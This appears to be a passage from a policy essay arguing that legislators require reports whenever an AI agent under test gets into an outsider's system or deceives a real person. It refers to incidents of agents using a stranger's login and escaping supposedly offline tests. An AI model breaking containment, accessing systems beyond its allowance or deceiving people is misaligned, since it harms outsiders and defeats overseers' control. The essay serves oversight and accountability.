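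Legislators could also require a report whenever an agent under test gets into an outsider's system or tries to deceive a real person, whether or not anyone is harmed. Of the options, this restricts testing the least. Even 80 reports would be a small burden for a company that launches tens of thousands of agents in one series of tests. A report in May might have led a regulator to ask questions before July. But to file it, OpenAI's staff would have had to recognise what they had found, so the trigger should be a simple fact, such as the use of a stranger's login, rather than a judgement about catastrophic risk.

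The main objection is that reports give regulators and plaintiffs material to use against the company. California's complaint cites OpenAI's own count of its losses of control, while Google said nothing until a newspaper asked and doesn't seem to have faced a similar suit. A company that sees this may search its old transcripts less carefully. Legislators could reduce the problem by barring fines based on a prompt and honest report, while keeping heavy penalties for hiding an incident. The AI Act already offers similar protection in regulatory sandboxes.

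Mandatory reports would complement containment conditions by showing which conditions fail in practice. Reporting should probably come first, because it needs no agreement on the right kind of sandbox and would also cover tests in which the tester wrongly believed the agent was offline.
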